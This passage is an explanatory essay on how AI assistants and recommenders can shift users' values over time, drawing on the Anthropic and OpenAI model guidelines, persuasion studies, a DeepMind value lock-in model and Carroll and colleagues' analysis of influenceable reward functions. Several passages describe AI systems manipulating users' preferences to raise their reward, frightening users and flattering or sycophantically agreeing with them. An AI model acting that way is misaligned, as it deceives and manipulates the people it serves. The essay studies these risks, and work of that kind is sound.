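|---|---|---|
| Immediate wants | Balance requests against the user's longer-term interests | Follow instructions within a chain of command |
| Deeper goals | Give frank advice suited to the person's situation, as a knowledgeable friend would | Work out the user's goals and clarify uncertain details |
| Wellbeing | Support long-term flourishing, and direct people to emergency services if a life is at risk | Avoid serious harm to users, and give critical feedback where appropriate |
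| Autonomy | Treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them | Help people make their own decisions, without steering them towards an agenda |

According to Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ with sharper focus on ethics and safety*, Anthropic wants Claude to serve "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". Anthropic also wants Claude to "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*. These aims conflict when a user chooses something that seems likely to make them miserable. Anthropic leaves such cases to Claude's judgement, arguing that a fixed rule, such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns to emotions, could make Claude care more about following procedure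 than about the person.

OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. In a March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue independently. It wants them to follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result, and gives respect for human autonomy as a reason. In its early 2025 revision of the document, OpenAI also asked models to understand the user's goals and offer criticism when appropriate.

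Under either document, an assistant could write the student's essay and mention that she will have to defend it in a seminar. Anthropic's wording gives the assistant more reason to raise the subject again if she has asked for an essay every week since September. This gives it more chances to help her, but also to misjudge what is good for her.

A model also doesn't always follow its specification. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue that users should be able to work out the relevant values with a system while using it. They asked 12 people who used language models for research to keep diaries of responses that did not fit the situation, and then held four workshops. Participants mostly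 described failed tasks, unexpected answers and social awkwardness, and seldom mentioned abstract ethical violations. They proposed controls such as sliders and maps, but some thought the right response was not to use the model at all. The participants came from the researchers' own academic networks, so other users might want something different.

### Do assistants change people's minds?

The best evidence that assistants influence their users concerns opinions and beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite three experiments:

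- Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found in a randomised experiment that people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their own views on policy issues.
- Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. The effect lasted for at least two months.
- Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, when it had basic demographic information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time.

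Someone who stops believing a conspiracy theory has changed a belief rather than a goal, while a change in policy views could be either. The debates and the conspiracy conversations were also attempts to persuade. People usually turn to an assistant for help with something else, so the writing experiment is closer to everyday use.

Small influences could matter if enough people use the same AI model. Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026) extended a standard mathematical model of opinion to show how AI systems that mediate people's messages could amplify biases across a social network. Their result depends on the model's assumptions and does not measure how far opinions have moved.

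None of the three experiments followed people through months of daily use. To find out whether assistants change people's ultimate goals, researchers could give access to a randomly chosen group and ask everyone in the study, before and a year later, what they want from their work or friendships. They could then apply Bowles's test for a changed preference by checking whether any difference persists when the assistant is unavailable.

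### A model of value lock-in

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind used mathematics to explore what might happen if everyone had a personal assistant for a long time. They were concerned about value lock-in, in which a system holds people to their earlier values and slows any change to them.

Their model tracks three things. *V* is the user's values, and *M* is the assistant's record of them. *E*, which they call the environment, is the set of values that would serve the user best in current conditions. As a population ages, for example, people might do better if they placed more value on caring for relatives. For one user and one assistant, the equations are

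rate of change of *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

rate of change of *M* = λ(*V* − *M*).

The user learns from the environment at rate *w*, and the assistant updates its record at rate λ. The assistant also draws the user towards that record with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" but acknowledge that this use of the term is unusual. Because α measures how much the assistant influences the user, a very accurate assistant could have a low α.

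Now suppose the environment moves at a constant speed *v*. Eventually the user and the assistant's record move at the same speed, each some distance behind. The second equation then gives *v* = λ(*V* − *M*), so the record trails the user by *v*/λ. Putting this into the first equation gives *v* = −α*v*/λ + *w*(*E* − *V*), and therefore

*E* − *V* = (α + λ)/(λ*w*) × *v*.

The factor in front of *v* is also the number of time steps by which the user is out of date. The table uses *w* = 0.05.

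| α | λ | User behind the environment | Assistant's record behind the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps | 30 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 50 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 130 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 42 steps |

Even without influence from the assistant, the user is 20 steps behind, because people take time to learn. A strong pull towards old values multiplies the delay by six. In the last row, a record that updates faster removes most of the added delay, because the assistant then pulls the user towards values they held only a moment ago.

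Users in this model have little reason to notice the problem. They decide whether to use the assistant by how closely its record matches their current values, and the gap between the two is *v*/λ regardless of α. If the environment moves 0.002 units a step and λ is 0.1, the gap is 0.02, and with the paper's default settings people use the assistant 99.8% of the time, whether they are 40 or 120 steps out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and show that a sycophantic assistant, which hides the gap, would make it harder to escape.

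They also simulated populations of users who influence one another. After a sudden change in the environment, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants. The word "trapped" may overstate this result, because in the two equations above a user always catches up eventually once the environment stops changing. With λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, closing half the gap takes about 14 steps if α is 0, 25 if α is 0.1 and 80 if α is 0.5. The simulation ended 120 steps after the change. By these equations, users with α = 0.5 would still have had more than a third of the gap to close at that point.

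Delay could spread to institutions if they follow public opinion. In an extended version of the model, the environment moves partly under outside pressure and partly towards the population's average values. If institutions respond as fast as people learn and λ is still 0.1, society changes at half the speed of the outside pressure when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1 and a seventh when α is 0.5.

### Assumptions behind the lock-in

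The model produces lock-in largely because of the term α(*M* − *V*), which is based on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their own past values. The persuasion experiments give little support for this, because in them AI moved people away from their initial views. Sycophancy is better evidence, since an assistant that agrees with everything people say may well make them slower to reconsider. An assistant could also pull everyone towards its developer's values. Tomašev and colleagues examine this in another extension, in which the differences between groups shrink.

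The model also assumes that an assistant does not affect how fast people learn from the world. But an assistant might speed this up by explaining a new law, describing how other people live or pointing out that a plan is failing. If it doubled *w* from 0.05 to 0.1 while α and λ were both 0.1, the user's delay would fall from 40 steps to 20, the same as with no assistant. Whether assistants slow people down therefore depends on two effects that nobody has measured together.

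Tomašev and colleagues also assume that people are better off when they adapt to the environment. They acknowledge that this can be false, for instance when a society is abandoning protections for human rights. In that case, an assistant that kept reminding people of their earlier values might do some good. They also give all users and assistants the same settings and leave out births and deaths, although Inglehart thought that much value change comes from new generations.

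As a remedy, the paper proposes reducing α whenever a user falls behind the environment. In its simulations, this was not enough by itself, because the assistant's record stayed near the old values and later pulled the user back. Raising λ at the same time worked better. Both adjustments depend on knowing the distance between *V* and *E*, so in real life someone would have to decide which values current conditions call for. The paper describes this part as an abstraction that developers would have to approximate with other signals.

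Raising λ permanently would avoid that decision, but an assistant that updates too readily can mistake a brief departure from someone's values for a change in them. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during a negotiation because her manager told her to. An assistant with a high λ might conclude that she no longer cares much about honesty and draft her next email to the client accordingly.

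## Which goals to serve when a person's goals change

Even if an assistant had a perfect record of what its user wanted last year and wants today, its developers would still need a rule for when the two conflict. Philosophers worked on this problem long before AI researchers did, mostly by asking how people should make decisions that will affect a future self with different values.

### A poet, a fox and a parent

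In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit recalls that when he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, and he asks whether his earlier desire still gives him any reason to write poems. Another philosopher, Richard Brandt, thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years earlier.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Elster called such preferences adaptive, and distinguished them from those of someone who deliberately trains herself to be content with less, because adaptive preferences form unintentionally. A designer who measured only whether the fox had what he wanted would see no benefit in lowering the vine. A family that has never been able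 to afford more than 16°C might likewise tell a heating company that 16°C suits it. Adaptation is often sensible, since people who accept that they will never play professional tennis are probably happier for it. But it makes present satisfaction a poor measure of how well a product serves people.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences, such as becoming a parent, that change what people value and that they cannot fully imagine beforehand. Someone who doesn't want children can ask parents whether they are glad they had children, but parenthood has changed what those parents value. Paul doubts that people can make such choices by comparing how good each outcome would be for them. She suggests that they instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

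### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that people facing these decisions should think of themselves as a group of past, present and future selves. Each self assigns a utility to every outcome, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average of those utilities. Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, and had seen some friends' values change when they became parents.

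In one of his examples, Aneri can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer for her local council. Police work offers very little room for self-direction, so she would find it frustrating if her values stayed the same. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more and enjoy the work.

| Utility of each job | Past self | Present self | Future self in that job |
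|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation officer | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If Aneri ignores her past self and gives her present and future selves equal weight, police work scores 6.5 and conservation 5, so she should join the police. If she gives her present self 80% of the weight, police work scores 4.4 and conservation still scores 5. Conservation becomes the better choice once her present self's weight passes 5/7, or about 71%.

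The theory does not specify which weight is right for Aneri. Pettigrew accepts this because he finds that rationality places few constraints on the weights. He instead offers considerations, chiefly that people may care more about selves they are closely connected to by memories, beliefs, values or past sacrifices. Someone who practised music for years and then suddenly came to prefer physics could reasonably give some weight to her earlier ambition, because her past selves' work helped her get a university place. Future selves with very different values would get less weight. In another example, Fernando wants to promise part of his pension to charity but knows that in retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. The more extreme his future self's preferences become, the less weight Fernando gives them, so they cannot outweigh his present preferences just by being strong.

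These suggestions may help people making their own decisions, but they are less helpful to a company that makes decisions for its users, because it could probably find reasonable-looking weights that favoured its product. Pettigrew's method also requires the utilities of different selves to be on the same scale, and a company would have to estimate that scale from clicks or ratings.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

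In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences software should serve when its own actions can change them. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step, the software observes a state *s* and takes an action *a*, which leads to a new state *s*′. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) scores the step. The software looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

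Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for whatever in a person's mind affects how they judge the software's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change both the state and θ, with probabilities *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*). Each value of θ has its own reward function, *R*θ, so the same event can receive several scores. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under all the reward functions.

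In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and if it then leaves him alone, he changes back.

| | Original Bob's score | Converted Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | +10 | −100 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur. At the first step, Bob is still his original self, so the content scores −100. By the second step he has changed, and the same content scores +100, bringing the total to 0. The third step raises it to 100. If the system had left him alone, the totals would have been 10, 20 and 30. After *H* steps, constant exposure scores 100*H* − 200 and leaving him alone scores 10*H*. The system therefore does best by leaving Bob alone if its horizon is one or two steps, and by converting him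 if its horizon is any longer.

The original Bob would object. He wants the system never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. He would score three steps of exposure at −300, while the converted Bob would score them at +300.

Having the original Bob score conversion far below −100, to reflect how bad he thinks it is, would not settle the matter. If he may lower his score to stop the system from converting him, the converted Bob may raise his own in response, and neither has a reason to stop. Adding up scores can even lead a system to do something that every version of a person opposes. Suppose a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, but once influenced, scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone, but over three steps the system can total 45 by influencing the person twice and then stopping, and only 15 by never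 starting.

Pettigrew's method does not settle Bob's case either. If both versions of Bob use the same scale, the method favours converting him over three steps whenever his original self has less than 45% of the weight. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that the weights and the scores are separate, since the original Bob's scores may already reflect how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later.

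### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system. The table shows what each would lead the system to do with Bob before he has seen any conspiracy theories, and with Derek, a character adapted from Parfit's example. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An assistant could motivate him to, but he would then hate the life. (Parfit himself only lost interest.)

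| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
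| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next action only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

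Real-time reward permits any conversion whose gains outweigh its losses by the horizon. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Final reward permits even more conversions, because only the person's final goals count. Even with a horizon of a single step, the system would convert Bob, because he would score that step +100 afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to training an assistant on ratings that people give after reading a whole answer, which rewards the assistant for winning them over by any means, including flattery.

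Myopic reward keeps a system from pursuing plans that would raise its reward only later. It still permits clickbait, which gets a good reaction at once but makes people trust the feed less afterwards. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss of trust into account. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. If a company chooses each video by its predicted effect on the length of the whole visit, and keeps retraining on the results, the system may behave as if it planned ahead.

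The natural shifts reward, which resembles the 2022 proposal for recommender systems, allows for changes that would have happened anyway. But it doesn't reward a system for helping people develop better preferences than they would have without the system. The constrained real-time reward blocks every change the system might cause, good or bad.

Under privileged reward, the system may do whatever the designer's chosen preferences favour, so the designer has to choose them well. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested the preferences people would have if they "knew more, thought faster". People can't be put in that condition and asked what they prefer, so someone has to guess.

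Carroll and colleagues invented these cases to show that each objective can fail or be too cautious. They did not estimate how often real systems behave this way. They also assumed the system knows how every version of the person would score every action. Real developers would have to estimate those scores, which makes the problem harder.

### How serving initial preferences can do harm

Optimizing for people's initial reward can harm them in two ways, even though it seems safe because a system that ignores their later preferences appears to have no reason to change those preferences.

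A system that serves the goals a person had when he first used it can keep him from changing. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. It would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovered by chance, it would convert him again. Asking him for his preferences once a year might not help, because the system would have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he would ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot trained on what a user endorses on the first day could likewise encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. This lock-in follows from the objective itself and doesn't require the pull that Tomašev and colleagues built into their model.

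A system can also change people in order to satisfy the preferences they started with. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Derek wanted to be a poet, so his assistant turns him into one and keeps encouraging him even though he now scores his life at −10 per step. Lowering that score any further would not change what the system should do, because the scores Derek gives after he changes do not count.

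The same thing can happen with an ordinary goal. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks only one. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. His score then rises from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new one, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

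### A veto for every version of a person

Carroll and colleagues designed the eighth objective, ParetoUD, to permit only influence that is unambiguously desirable. A policy π passes if every version of the person that the system could bring about likes it at least as much as inaction:

*EU*θ(π) ≥ *EU*θ(inaction) for every θ,

where *EU*θ is the expected total score according to that version. The system then chooses a policy that passes and that no other passing policy can improve on for one version without making it worse for another.

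The test works well when a person's possible selves broadly agree. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, though it has no reason under the test to favour one.

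The different versions of Bob disagree. Over ten steps, the original Bob gives inaction a score of 100. A single exposure would reduce that score to −10, so he vetoes exposure and only inaction passes. This outcome is common because one dissenting version can rule out a policy, while inaction always passes when compared with itself. The more ways a system could change someone, the more versions have a veto, including versions that only manipulation would create. For example, if a news service could turn a reader into a conspiracy theorist, that possible version of the reader could veto the service's fact-checking.

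Despite this caution, the test permits the assistant to frighten Charlie. The anxious Charlie judges both options as an anxious person, and rates drinking two units above drinking one. The test doesn't check whether any version of Charlie thinks becoming anxious was worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent people's wishes about their own preferences, and suggest adding a way to do so.

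### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

Most people would judge Bob's case differently if he had changed his mind after reading good evidence. So some philosophers have looked for tests based on how a change comes about or whether the person endorses it. Much of this work concerns nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options.

According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off afterwards by their own judgement. The converted Bob would say he was better off. In 2022 Pettigrew suggested a stricter condition, that people must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this condition to long series of actions. The stricter condition protects the original Bob, who would not agree to the change, but it also rules out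 some influence that people would later be grateful for.

Being glad of a choice afterwards is a weak test of that choice, even without manipulation. Pettigrew imagines choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel, knowing that whichever he reads will absorb him so much that he will be glad he chose it. He can't use his future gladness to decide between them, because he would be glad either way.

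A person can also endorse the change itself. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. An assistant that served only his current preferences would recommend another serious film, while one that helped him loosen up would change his preferences in a direction he had chosen. Pettigrew does not think such wishes should always prevail, because they would then override everything else a person values.

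Another test is whether people know how a system influences them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as hidden influence, so one remedy is to tell people what a system is doing and why. If Bob knew that his feed contained conspiracy theories because believers watch more videos, he might leave. But people can know about an influence and still give in to it, as gamblers often do. A company also cannot disclose effects it has never measured.

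Another test is whether an influence works through the person's own reasoning. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch contrast rational persuasion with nudges that exploit flaws in how people make decisions. On this test, an assistant may show Charlie accurate information about dehydration but may not exaggerate the danger to frighten him. The distinction is useful, but an assistant that chooses which facts to mention and when could persuade someone of almost anything with true statements.

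It also helps to ask whether a person's beliefs or goals have changed, since θ does not distinguish between the two. If Bob now watches conspiracy theory videos because he believes their false claims, one can criticise the system for misleading him without deciding which version of Bob has the better goals. That criticism does not apply if he knows the claims are false and has come to enjoy them.

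### Paternalism and the effects of doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want. If it does, she will have more energy and wish that it would always nudge her, even when she is tired and objects.

Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. But no rule based only on the scores and the effects of each action could distinguish the two cases. A designer who treats them differently is relying on something outside the model, such as the view that exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories are not. People who judge changes in a whole society's values also need a standard beyond the facts about what changed.

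Acting on that view could be called paternalistic, because it overrides people's wishes for their own good. Diana may have had a long day and be entitled to an evening on the couch. A trainer that ignores her wishes because a fitter Diana would approve could use the same reasoning to justify almost any pressure. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) observes that philosophers have written at length about what changing preferences mean for rational choice, but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

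The charge is weaker when people have asked for help in advance. Unlike Diana, Carroll and colleagues' character Alice tells her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. When she later asks for fast food and tells it to ignore her earlier instruction, the assistant has to override one of her two requests. Many participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment made a similar choice when they set limits on their phone use that they could not immediately lift. But Alice may have learned something since she gave her first instruction, and an assistant that she could never release from it would treat that first decision as infallible.

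Someone worried about paternalism may conclude that a system should do nothing when in doubt. The usual reply is that doing nothing also shapes people. If the trainer stays silent, Diana keeps scrolling, which may become a habit. Kanwal and Tran argue that any design makes some actions easier and others harder, and so affects what people learn to want. They also point out that schools try to develop fairness and self-control in children, and public health campaigns try to change people's wish to smoke.

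This reply shows that designers cannot avoid responsibility by being passive, but it does not make a system that searches for ways to change people as acceptable as a default they can easily override. It also complicates any test that uses inaction as its baseline. A social media company has to put posts in some order. Researchers have variously compared its feed with a chronological feed, random posts and no platform at all, and a feed could pass the test against one baseline and fail it against another.

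### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran propose regulating how AI systems affect the development of people's preferences, an approach they call Constructive Alignment. A system would act to improve a person's estimated well-being over time, within five constraints.

| Constraint | What the system should avoid |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Creating too much conflict between immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values |
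| Reflective endorsement | Outcomes that the person would reject when looking back |
| Bounded influence | Moving preferences too far or too fast, compared with a baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Making people more mistaken about facts that affect their preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Closing off a person's options when it is unsure what they want |

Using several constraints helps because each can rule out cases that another allows. Kanwal and Tran define reflective endorsement by the person's preferences at the end of the period, the same standpoint that made final reward so permissive, so Bob's conversion would satisfy it. But the conversion would probably violate epistemic integrity if the theories were false, and bounded influence if the baseline was leaving him alone. Derek's career in poetry would fail reflective endorsement. Diana's case remains open. The trainer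 tells her nothing false and she is glad afterwards, so the answer may depend on how much influence the limits allow.

Bounded influence is the most precisely defined of the five. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran set two limits:

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step,

where *B* is a total budget for influence and δ is meant to limit the speed of change.

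The controller that cooled a living room by a tenth of a degree a week shows how these limits would work. Suppose the household's preferred temperature fell with the room's, from 21°C to 19°C over twenty weeks, and would otherwise have stayed at 21°C. The weekly gaps between the household's preference and 21°C, which grow from 0.1 to 2.0 degrees, add up to 21, within a budget of 30. But the two-degree gap continues to count every week, so the controller would exceed its budget in week 25, five weeks after the household's preference stopped changing.

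As written, the second limit restricts how far preferences are from the baseline, rather than how fast they move. If δ is 1.5 degrees, the slow controller breaks the limit in week 16, while a controller that somehow shifted the household's preference by 1.5 degrees in a single week would comply. Comparing each week's gap with the previous week's would be closer to what Kanwal and Tran intend. They present their mathematics as a sketch and expect others to revise it.

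### Who would set the limits

Kanwal and Tran do not give values for the budget, the other tolerances or the baseline. They call these open research questions that involve value judgments as well as facts. In education, for instance, they suggest comparing a system with a human tutor, since tutors are supposed to change their pupils. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. But somebody would have to decide which preferences belong on that list.

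Developers are the obvious candidates to set the limits because they have the data and can change the software. But if people whose preferences have shifted spend more time or money on the product, developers also have the strongest reason to set loose limits. Carroll and colleagues note that such commercial pressure would add to the problems they describe, which arise even when a system is designed only to benefit its users.

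Users could set their own limits, as Alice did. This would accommodate both those who want an assistant to challenge them and those who want it to stay out of their lives. But a system that can change what people want can also change how much influence they are willing to accept. A waiting period before any increase in the budget would give users time to reconsider, but only if the system didn't try to persuade them during that period.

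Legislators or regulators could set limits that neither companies nor users can relax. They would be well placed to require independent measurements, which most users could not carry out themselves. Letting a government decide how far a system may move people's political or religious values, and in which direction, would be more dangerous because the government would have an interest in the answer. The limits could instead rest on terms that everyone affected could accept, which is the approach Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour for an assistant's social role. People who disagree about religion might still agree that an assistant should not try to convert anyone who hasn't asked to discuss it.

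Kanwal and Tran would apply stricter requirements to systems with more influence, and simpler ones to systems whose effects are small and brief. A heating controller might then need only a notice that it is lowering the temperature and a button to stop it, while a companion system that someone talks to every day would need regular checks on how that person's preferences are changing.
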